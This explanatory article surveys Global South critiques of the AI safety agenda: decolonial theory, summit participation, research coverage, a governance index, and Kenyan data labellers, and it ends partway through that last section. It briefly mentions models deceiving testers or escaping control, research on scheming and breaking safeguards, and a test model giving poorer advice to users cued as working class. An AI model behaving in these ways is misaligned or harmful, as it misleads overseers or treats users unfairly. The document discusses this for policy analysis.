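# Global South and Majority World critiques of the AI safety agenda

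## The arguments and who makes them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. In its widest sense, it covers everything from a biased hiring tool to the loss of human control over machines. Since the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, governments and companies have concentrated on a narrower body of work, the AI safety agenda. It consists of research, company policies, government testing institutes and summits that deal chiefly with severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Those risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that deceive their testers or escape human control. The most extreme is existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or collapses permanently.

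Many scholars, campaigners and officials from the Global South, or concerned with it, object to the AI safety agenda. The Global South is a political name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Some writers prefer Majority World or Global Majority, terms that cover much the same regions and emphasise that most people live there. Some critics treat talk of extinction as a diversion, while others call it legitimate and want the agenda broadened. They broadly agree that a few rich countries and companies have decided which dangers count as safety problems, while people elsewhere label the data, supply the minerals and live with systems that nobody tested for them.

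### Coloniality and the Asilomar principles

Part of the theory behind this writing is older than the summits. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac aim to help AI researchers foresee harm by drawing on colonial history. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, and the third at Oxford. One of their complaints is that the drafters of the Asilomar principles, an early safety document from 2017, concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They accept that both matter, but say the drafters overlooked that people in the conflict zones of developing countries feel risks to peace and security first, and did not ask whose values the principles represented. The Asilomar text does mention cultural diversity and the wide sharing of benefits, so it is easier to defend the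 weaker complaint that the drafters named those goals without settling who would interpret them.

The central idea is coloniality, the pattern of power between coloniser and colonised that outlasts colonial rule. Under that rule, colonial powers took territory, exploited land and labour, and controlled social institutions directly. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, Mohamed and colleagues look for coloniality in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They then apply the idea to computing. Digital spaces resemble territory because outsiders can extract value from them, and a large technology company can relate to its users as an imperial capital related to its provinces.

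They distinguish three forms of harm and identify five "sites" where these occur. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems extend one group's dominance over another. This happens in algorithmic decision-making, such as predictive policing in New Delhi or sentencing and policing tools in the United States. In algorithmic exploitation, the industry benefits disproportionately by taking advantage of people who are often already marginalised. Its two sites are the low-paid work of "ghost workers" who label training data and beta-testing, in which companies try unfinished software on real users. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. One site is national and international AI policy, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused in 2019 to sign a G20 declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their interests. The other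 is development work, including "AI for Good" projects, where donors may bring a technical fix that nobody local asked for.

The clearest example concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy based in Britain. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the firm developed and tested algorithmic tools during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British ones. It chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. This is called ethics dumping, which means exporting a harmful or unethical practice to a place where weak laws or vulnerable people make it possible. A related term, ethics shirking, describes a company doing no more to protect people than the law demands. Mohamed and colleagues say the tools interfered in the elections and damaged social cohesion, but they don't estimate how many votes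 changed. Kenya's election also came after the firm's best-known American work, for the Trump campaign in 2016, which weakens the claim that Kenya was a testing ground for later American elections. The order of events doesn't affect their point about unequal legal protection, or their question of why the firm's conduct became an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies.

Mohamed and colleagues offer the location of many ghost workers in former colonies as partial evidence that colonial patterns continue. But most low-wage countries were once colonies, so an employer who cared only about wages would end up in many of the same places. Mohamed and colleagues could reply that colonial rule helped produce the low wages and weak labour law, and they cite economic research linking present inequality to past colonial activity. Coloniality is then a claim about underlying causes,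 and does not by itself predict which system will do harm next or show that a remedy aimed at colonial legacies would work better than ordinary labour inspections.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics and do not call for an end to technical safety work. The first is a "critical technical practice", in which engineers question the assumptions in their work while they build, instead of adding an ethics review at the end. This includes safety researchers, who already study the specification problem, a mismatch between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues want them also to ask who these people are, and to treat social safety alongside technical safety. The second tactic is reverse tutelage, in which those at the centre learn from those at the edge. Their example is a system for scoring toxic comments, whose developers improved later versions after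 affected users exposed its faults. The third is to build political communities that can contest a system or take ownership of it, as groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning network, have begun to do.

### Who owns the systems

The colonial comparison becomes more pointed and easier to dispute when a critic applies it to named companies. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) contrasts the old colonialism, which governments imposed by force, with a new kind that technology monopolies drive for profit. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping population density across most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company made itself the authority on where Africans live and described the project in the language of aid.

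She also argues that imported tools are poorly suited to the places that import them. As a comparison, she cites a 2019 study which found that mammography, though successful in rich countries, was not effective in reducing breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. She says that imports also crowd out local makers, and that Nigeria imports 90% of its software. That figure comes from a campaigning website and covers all software, so it is evidence of general dependence on imports more than of dependence on imported AI.

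Birhane's more concrete example is digital lending. Branch and Tala, two leading loan apps in Kenya, run from California, and lenders of this type judge borrowers by browsing history, location and other phone data. Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, reported a profit of $620 million in 2019, and Britain's Vodafone held 40% of its shares. Birhane calls this profiting from poverty. But the Kenyan state held another 35%, which complicates an account of foreign extraction. She does not reject AI as such, or even all Western AI. She objects to a business model, and she praises an AI system that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to spot disease in cassava plants.

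By 2026 her criticism had shifted to AI's promised benefits. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published before that year's India AI Impact Summit, she argued that hunger and violence against women call for political will and negotiation, which software cannot supply. In her view, companies use "AI for good" to deflect criticism. She would drop the phrase, support small community projects that do not make this claim, and have governments demand sound evidence of benefit before they buy. Vendors would then have to document benefits, whereas now critics usually have to document harm. She also called it scary that some African governments embrace the idea that AI will "leapfrog" the continent into prosperity. She suspects that freedoms and knowledge will slowly erode, though this may take years to confirm.

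In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams examines how those governments came to want AI. She traces the turn to January 2016, when Klaus Schwab announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Cyril Ramaphosa, then the country's deputy president, attended and brought the idea back to South Africa, and as president he sought a commission of experts to develop a national response. Adams recalls a meeting of South African social scientists that same year at which AI seemed remote compared with food security, housing and violence against women. She argues that the promise of AI benefiting everyone hid the profit motive behind the technology and meant that countries unable to keep pace would fall behind. As evidence, she cites a rise in South Africa's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, since the commission began. A commission could hardly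 have changed that number in a few years, so the rise shows only that the promised inclusive growth has not arrived. *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (2024), an article published the following month, cites a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that China, North America and Europe would take 84% of the $15.7 trillion that AI might add to the world economy by 2030.

Adams's view of existential risk is more political. According to the University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), her book links warnings of a threat to humankind with the struggle between the United States and China to control the technology. This link is relevant to who gains from safety rules, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is, because a government can have selfish reasons for repeating a true warning. She still contributes to the field. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and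 colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of frontier models as universal but unequal in their effects, and calls for an African AI Safety Institute.

### What counts as safe

Another criticism concerns how safety is defined and how models are tested. Chinasa Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, argues that Western ways of knowing shape the usual idea of safety and that its advocates often favor abstract future scenarios over harms people suffer now. As evidence, she cites benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, has limited coverage outside Western languages and contexts, and TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE rely on American law, politics and culture. Developers have also advertised scores on the US bar exam. She suggests adding the West African school-leaving certificate,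 Brazil's national secondary exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

Most of these tests measure knowledge or language skill, so their results are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Okolo's argument is therefore strongest when it is about reliability, because developers who seldom examine a model in a language cannot know how it will behave in that language. She also makes constructive proposals and points to groups already doing safety work in the Global South, including the ILINA Program in Africa, AI Safety Asia and AI Safety Colombia.

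*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives the clearest account of what the tests leave out. Liz Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, separates model risk from deployment risk. Model risk is danger from what a system can do, such as deceive people or assist an attack. Deployment risk comes from how institutions use a system, such as a credit score that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, or a welfare system with no appeal. A model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm in a new country because its surroundings have changed.

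The same reasoning applies to rules. A transparency report protects people where courts, regulators and journalists can act on what it discloses. Orembo argues that those who write such rules take these working institutions for granted, along with reliable electricity and formal jobs that leave records. Where these are missing, a rule may do nothing. She calls the frontier concerns legitimate and deserving of serious attention. Like Segun and colleagues, she wants a regional safety institute, run through the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could build one alone.

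Orembo's distinction between the two risks is less clear than it looks. One of her examples is a UN scientific panel's finding that translation systems have rendered antibiotics as insecticides. That is a defect of the model, and a laboratory in London or San Francisco could find it before release by testing the language. But no test of the model would reveal that the welfare system lacks an appeal. Some of the problems she lists therefore call for broader testing by existing institutes, while others call for courts and regulators, which no safety institute can supply.

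### Existential hazards in the present

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale make a bolder argument, applying the word "existential" to harms that vulnerable people face now. They hold that AI already exposes these people to military, economic and environmental risks equal in magnitude and moral weight to those that writers on superintelligence predict. They reason from disaster research that the harm an event does depends on both the hazard and how exposed and fragile people are, so a shock that a rich society absorbs may destroy a poor one. For military risks, they cite drone strikes in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and a UN report that autonomous weapons attacked retreating forces in Libya. For economic risks, they cite chatbots replacing call-centre staff in places such as the Philippines, and for environmental risks, mining and electronic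 waste.

Singh and Vale's evidence does not support so strong a comparison with human extinction. Many of the strikes they count involved aircraft that people controlled remotely, and they give no figures showing that job losses or e-waste are on that scale. They also dispute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "existential" risk. He meant the loss of humanity's whole future, while they mean threats to the survival of particular populations. Orembo uses "existential" in a similar way, for "slow violence" that destroys livelihoods. A critic can hold that such losses deserve priority without claiming that they are as large as human extinction.

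Singh and Vale also use Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe. It includes a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irremediable way. They propose that a future of advanced AI built on ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South would qualify. It might, if later generations could not undo the misery, but Singh and Vale do not argue that question. Their essay ends with the accusation that far-off apocalypses distract from real hazards.

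### Five claims and what would test them

These writings contain five claims, and a reader can accept some without the others.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation: few countries and companies set the agenda | Southern members are scarce where safety standards take shape, or their objections leave the final texts unchanged | Southern governments and researchers alter what those bodies study or adopt |
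| Coverage: the agenda omits Southern harms | Models pass safety tests, then fail in languages or settings the tests left out | Existing tests already predict the failures, or safety bodies study them in proportion to their scale |
| Burden: the South bears the costs of building AI | Labelling, mining and waste work brings poor pay or injury while the gains go elsewhere | Workers do better than in comparable local jobs and their countries share the gains |
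| Distraction: existential risk draws attention from present harm | Money, staff or public concern for present harm falls because attention to existential risk rises | Both rise together, or people who hear existential warnings care just as much about present harm |
| Control: safety rules restrict Southern access and choice | A safety rule denies or delays access to models or chips, or displaces a local rule | The restrictions come from trade rivalry or price, or Southern governments freely choose the same rules |

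Several of these tests are harder to apply than they look. Counting seats tests only part of the claim about participation. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisers can invite Southern delegates in fair numbers without giving them more power to set agendas or distribute resources. The claim that AI safety distracts from other problems requires evidence that the field's money or people would otherwise have gone to those problems. If the field has never studied welfare systems, for example, that omission is enough to support the claim that its coverage is incomplete, but it does not show that the field drew anyone away from studying them.

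The dispute over burden is partly one of principle. Mohamed and colleagues define exploitation by how unevenly the benefits are shared, so a labelling job could be exploitative even if it pays better than other local work. Someone who asks only whether the worker is better off will conclude that the same job is not exploitative. Mixed motives complicate the dispute over control. If Washington limits chip exports and cites safety, the restriction affects a buyer in Nairobi whatever the real reason, but it counts against the safety agenda only if safety was the reason.

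### Who speaks for the South

One objection is that the South is too varied to have a single critique. Png, a critic of the dominant agenda, concedes much of this. She writes of "Souths" with different political regimes, levels of development and interests, and with opinions that range from hope of leapfrogging to fear of a new colonialism. China fits neither side of the divide. Its companies compete with the American giants, and observers describe its digital investments abroad both as neocolonial and as an alternative to Western domination. Rich countries also have poor and marginalised communities, and poor countries have rich ones. *Decolonial AI*, by Mohamed and colleagues, likewise cautions against reducing experience to "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. Some of its cases come from the North, including a predictive policing experiment in New Orleans and a child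 welfare algorithm aimed first at Māori families in New Zealand.

Png uses a court case from Kenya to show that governments and their citizens also often have different aims. When the government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued, arguing that the system violated rights to privacy and equality. A diplomat who demands faster access to AI and a campaigner who wants to stop a government database may both invoke the Global South, but granting one request can rule out the other.

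Some of the critics work in Europe or America, which raises a second doubt. Birhane works in Dublin, Okolo wrote her commentary as a fellow at Brookings, and Singh and Vale were doctoral candidates in Edinburgh and Leiden. *Decolonial AI* had two co-authors who were employees of a frontier laboratory. Adams, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, is now executive director of a Cambridge research centre, though she also founded the Global Center on AI Governance and co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy. Orembo sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, and the African safety agenda has 25 authors, most of whom gave African institutions as their base. A post in Europe or America does not make an argument false, but it does limit what the critic can claim to represent. The pull of those posts is also some evidence that resources for such work are concentrated in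 the North.

The representation problem matters most for critiques about participation and control, which demand a share of decisions and so have to say who should hold it. It matters much less for those about coverage and burden, because whether a prescription was mistranslated or a labeller went unpaid does not depend on who reports it. Segun and colleagues answer the problem through institutions. They accept that Africa is highly diverse, but argue that a shared history and a weak bargaining position justify a common stance, which they look to the African Union to coordinate. That gives the continent a recognised voice among governments, but it does not settle what happens when citizens are suing the government that represents them, as in Kenya.

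## Who takes part and what gets studied

### The Bletchley guest list

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Critics often cite its guest list as proof that a few countries set the agenda. The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host.

| Region | Governments on the list | Number |
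|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine | 8 |
| East, South and South-East Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 2 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
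| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | 1 |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the summit's joint statement, names a slightly different set of countries. It includes Chile but not New Zealand, which joined only in October 2024. Each list includes three of Africa's 54 states and no states from Central America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

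Whether that is a poor showing depends on the comparison. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the same month, calls the summit remarkable for including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Those seven made up a quarter of the governments present, counting the host. Shortly before the summit, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published by GovAI, a think tank invited to the summit, complained that earlier talks had taken place in forums that shut the South out, such as the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. That is slightly overstated, since India was about to chair the Global Partnership, but Bletchley was broader than the G7. The imbalance also predates the safety agenda. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*,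 cite a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which came from Europe and North America.

The Global South was much less represented among the other guests. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the government's list, one is African (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one is Latin American (the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina). One of the 40 companies and related organisations, Rise Networks, is Nigerian. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 had American headquarters.

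### Objections and the organisers' reply

Before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, protesting that it was a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also listed harms people already suffer, such as dismissal by algorithm and discredited predictive policing. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that Britain's Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. Most of the signatories he names are British, European, American or international bodies, so the letter is better evidence that trade unions were left out than that poorer countries were. Two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the summit's guest list.

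ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, called the guest list "far from inclusive" in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. A post on an LSE blog came closer to the Southern critique, objecting that Sunak's agenda left out Kenyan data labellers, dumped electronics, and the damage lithium mining does to Indigenous communities in South America. Inviting more delegates would have met that objection only if they could also add items to the agenda.

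Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in planning the summit, had defended the short guest list in advance. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that he cited the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, and Tech Monitor quotes him calling the event "narrowly focused on frontier risk". About 150 people came. The small venue explains why the list was short, but not how the organisers divided the places.

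A week after the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, answered questions from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Mian thought critics had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about existential ones. Clifford said he counted bias as a safety risk. The new British AI Safety Institute had shown one roundtable a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. This fairly answers the claim that the summit ignored present harms, but a demonstration about class in Britain does little to address the complaint about the South.

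### Who was in the room on the second day

Clifford also explained that the organisers had opened the first day to everyone and split the second into two sessions. Ministers from all 28 countries met in one while Sunak chaired the other, for "like-minded countries only", where governments and companies agreed to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on Sunak's session, lists ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes no African or Latin American countries, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines are also missing.

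When an MP asked about China, Clifford attributed its absence from the testing agreement to jurisdiction. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the two sides had little to test together. That doesn't explain the absence of India, Brazil or Kenya, where people were already using the Western models. His other reason, long-standing security cooperation, fits the list of participants better. Choosing participants on that basis meant a country could have millions of users of a model but no part in deciding how governments would test it. In the voluntary agreement, the participants said they would share results where they safely could with countries where companies deploy the models, and would look to help developing countries build testing capacity.

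Southern governments did have some influence on the texts. The declaration's principles include passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build capacity. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants raised the position of countries that lack the means to build AI but will still be affected by it, and agreed that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present ones. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI development work in Africa. However, the declaration's plan of work is about frontier risk and hardly addresses Southern concerns.

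The clearest exception is the scientific report that ministers commissioned on the second day. Each of the 28 countries could nominate an expert to advise the report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Clifford said this let them all take part equally. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers systemic risks as well as misuse and malfunction, a wider range than most companies cover in their own safety rules. The wider membership may have contributed to this range, but a report for governments would probably have been broader than a company policy anyway.

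### After Bletchley

Government AI safety institutes took over testing, and several of them formed an international network. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South. He did not count Singapore, a former colony that is now rich. Orembo writes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, and that even the established institutes see unreleased models only through voluntary arrangements with the companies.

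Thigo was speaking in New Delhi, at the first of these summits to be held in the Global South. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a turn towards a less Western agenda, in which India promoted "middle powers" and national control over AI. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, about 4,000 times as many as at Bletchley. Yet critics complained of corporate capture and said that civil society groups had been physically kept out. British unions had made much the same protest in 2023. Holding the summit in India gave more influence to the Indian government, but not necessarily to Indian citizens.

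India used its position to change what companies promised. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, major developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on benchmarks in many languages. Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission said this mattered to India, which has 22 official languages, because developers evaluate most models largely in English. Of all the events since 2023, this is the best evidence that Southern governments can alter the agenda, though the commitments are still only promises. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology services company Cognizant, said at the same summit that nobody faces a penalty for being unsafe.

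Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February, where Singh and Thigo made their comments. The network's founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations can spot risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a health chatbot that could miss an emergency because, in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water".

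The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI
- a taxonomy of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, including work on labour markets
- an evaluation of AI tools in health care

Nearly all of this concerns how people use AI, and none of it concerns biological weapons or loss of human control. So the founders are choosing their own subjects, but they are not yet contributing to the tests that the safety institutes regard as central. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras raised the concern that several such networks were starting at once and might compete.

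Thigo also said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If he is right, the participation problem affects more countries than Southern critics usually suggest. Most European governments don't set the agenda either, though more of them have attended the discussions.

### The United Nations

The UN has brought in more countries than any of the summits. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals and, according to the United Nations (2026), come from every region. The announcement does not give the number of members from each region. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

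The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven subject areas, including security, human rights, the economy, the environment and culture. The panel, with its broader membership, still considers catastrophic risk. Bengio introduced the report by warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species".

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Orembo, the organisers framed the safety session around interoperability, or making national rules compatible, so delegates spent little time discussing what safety is. Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. South Africa's delegate wanted frameworks that fit conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that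 evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

Orembo is only one observer, and she agrees with the complaints, but her report suggests how countries can all attend and still have unequal influence, since the topic of a session is fixed before anyone speaks. She adds that the small UN secretariat will rely on others for background work between meetings, which favours whoever has researchers to spare.

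### What researchers publish

Mírian Silva, a researcher in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society institute in New York, have made the largest count of what AI safety researchers study. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) focuses mainly on how the field treats harm to Black people. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics and society.

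Language models sorted the papers using only titles and abstracts. In the first pass, a model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning, with instructions to keep doubtful cases in safety or ethics. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue and recorded the topic, methods and harms of each remaining paper. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. As a check, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a second model from another company, and one of them reviewed 131 labels on which the two models disagreed. She agreed with the original label in 73% of cases. This check would not catch mistakes that both models made.

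The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers outnumbered them in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

That last contrast is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on the harms AI does to people, so the figure for ethics is high by definition. Their measure also does not count catastrophic risk by itself as a social harm, so an abstract about stopping a model from helping to start an epidemic could score zero. The largest topic in safety is interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and few abstracts on it would mention a victim.

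Their figures on research methods are harder to dismiss. Automated measurements appear in 94% of safety papers, while about 1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in use and 0.4% audit a system. Ethics researchers use these last three kinds of evidence far more often, though still in a minority of papers. If the danger comes from deployment, as Orembo argues, safety researchers will seldom find it because they rarely study deployed systems.

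Two other results complicate the critique. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, fall into the categories that Silva and Oduro group as catastrophic risk: control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Safety research at these conferences is mostly interpretability, attempts to break models' safeguards, and training models to behave as intended, so the papers do not show a field preoccupied with doomsday scenarios. The count of 28 probably understates how much work such scenarios inspire, because many people study interpretability out of fear of losing control of AI, and much research on dangerous capabilities appears in company reports and preprints, which the study leaves out.

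The study also found that ethics researchers seldom study the South. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 42, or about 1%, are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Another 58 are mainly about labour and data work, and 33 about environmental and societal impact. Each paper is assigned only one main topic, so a paper on bias in Hindi might be counted under fairness, and the true number of papers on Southern problems must be higher. Even so, moving money from safety to ethics would do little for research on Southern problems unless ethics researchers also changed what they study. The study has no matching category for safety papers, so it does not measure what share of them concerns the South.

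The study's findings on race do not fill that gap, because they do not measure geography. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Research on African American English would count as naming a Black community, while research on caste in India or on a digital identity scheme in Pakistan might not be counted at all. The results also depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition, modelled on the rules that leading AI companies set for themselves. This definition classes most work on social bias as ethics, and they concede that this makes part of their result true by construction. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition, and Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% of that study's safety papers as safety.

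To get around this, they also recorded the words used in each abstract, however the paper was classified. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, penalise speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. This count supports the coverage claim without depending on the definition. The finding about filters also suggests checking whether they penalise speakers of African and Asian languages, where the same filters are used.

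Publication counts by geography exist only for AI research in general. iAfrica, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83% of the world's AI publications between 2013 and 2024. China accounted for 17.8% in 2024. With so few African papers on AI, African work on safety would be scarce even if safety researchers and funders had no bias against it.

### Scoring countries

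Adams has approached coverage by assessing governments. Her Global Center on AI Governance publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores how well countries protect human rights as AI spreads. The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries. The center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes the method. Staff turned international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, into indicators. They then hired one local expert per country to collect evidence for each indicator from November 2023 to September 2025, which produced more than 68,000 data points.

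The indicators cover a government's laws and policies, the work of civil society, and the wider conditions that make protection possible. They span five areas: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The new edition separates having a policy from carrying it out, so researchers also looked for budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring. Each country gets a score out of 100.

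The world average is about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South average 27. Africa has the lowest regional average, at 22. The leading countries in each region overlap far more than these averages suggest.

| Region | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Europe | Norway 74.7, Italy 72.7, Ireland 71.4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil 63.3, Chile 61.9, Uruguay 57.0 |
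| Oceania | Australia 56.4, New Zealand 45.8 |
| Asia | Japan 55.7, Kyrgyz Republic 51.6, South Korea 47.7 |
| North America | Canada 55.2, United States 53.3 |
| Africa | Nigeria 45.9, Egypt 41.3, Kenya 39.5 |

Brazil and Chile outscore the United States, and Nigeria is just ahead of Singapore and China. Southern governments' policies now address an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, while the Northern average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. The South grew faster in percentage terms, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Of the new Southern policies, 78% are non-binding, against 42% in the North. Where Southern countries have a policy, researchers found signs of implementation in 45% of cases. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) lists weak institutions, scarce digital skills and poor infrastructure as the main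 obstacles in Africa.

On safety, the Center reports that governments are making rules quickly but concentrating on technical safeguards. It found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and only 49 had any policy on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. Only 36 had a working way for civil society groups to take part in governing AI, so many governments that ask for more influence internationally must be giving their own citizens little say.

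A country's score measures its rules and institutions, not whether its people are safer. A country with good laws may still suffer harm from a system built abroad. Each country is assessed by one expert, who can record only publicly available information, so a secretive government may look better than one with a free press. The score also does not measure influence or technical skill. Singapore ranks below the Kyrgyz Republic, even though Singapore joined the Bletchley testing agreement and the Kyrgyz Republic had no part in it. The standard is partly a Northern product, because the OECD's principles helped to shape the indicators, and the OECD is among the groups that GovAI accused of excluding the South.

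## Workers, deployed systems and language tests

Workers' accounts, court cases, audits and experiments on models provide more direct evidence of harm than scores for laws and policies do, but their limits differ. A worker's account can establish that a harm happened, but not how common it is. Researchers can use experiments to compare a model's answers across many languages, but this measures how often the answers are bad rather than how many people they hurt.

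### How safety filters depend on human labels

To build a safety filter, a company collects examples of material it wants to block, such as threats or descriptions of child abuse, and pays people to read each one and label it by category. Engineers train a small model on these labels until it can predict the category of new text. The company can then use this filter to clean its main model's training data and to check the main model's output before a user sees it.

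Human raters also shape the main model more directly by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Engineers use thousands of these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how a person would score any answer, and then adjust the main model until its answers score highly. Safety work therefore relies on data labour, the paid work of labelling, rating and filtering this material. Better filters may require more of the work that critics object to.

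Developers may be starting to rely less on human labelers. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they are turning to synthetic data and automatic feedback because good human labels are becoming a bottleneck. The change would spare some workers from disturbing material, but others would lose their jobs.

### The workers behind ChatGPT's filter

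In the best-known case, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that OpenAI had relied on workers in Nairobi, Kenya, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, and the workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage he had read.

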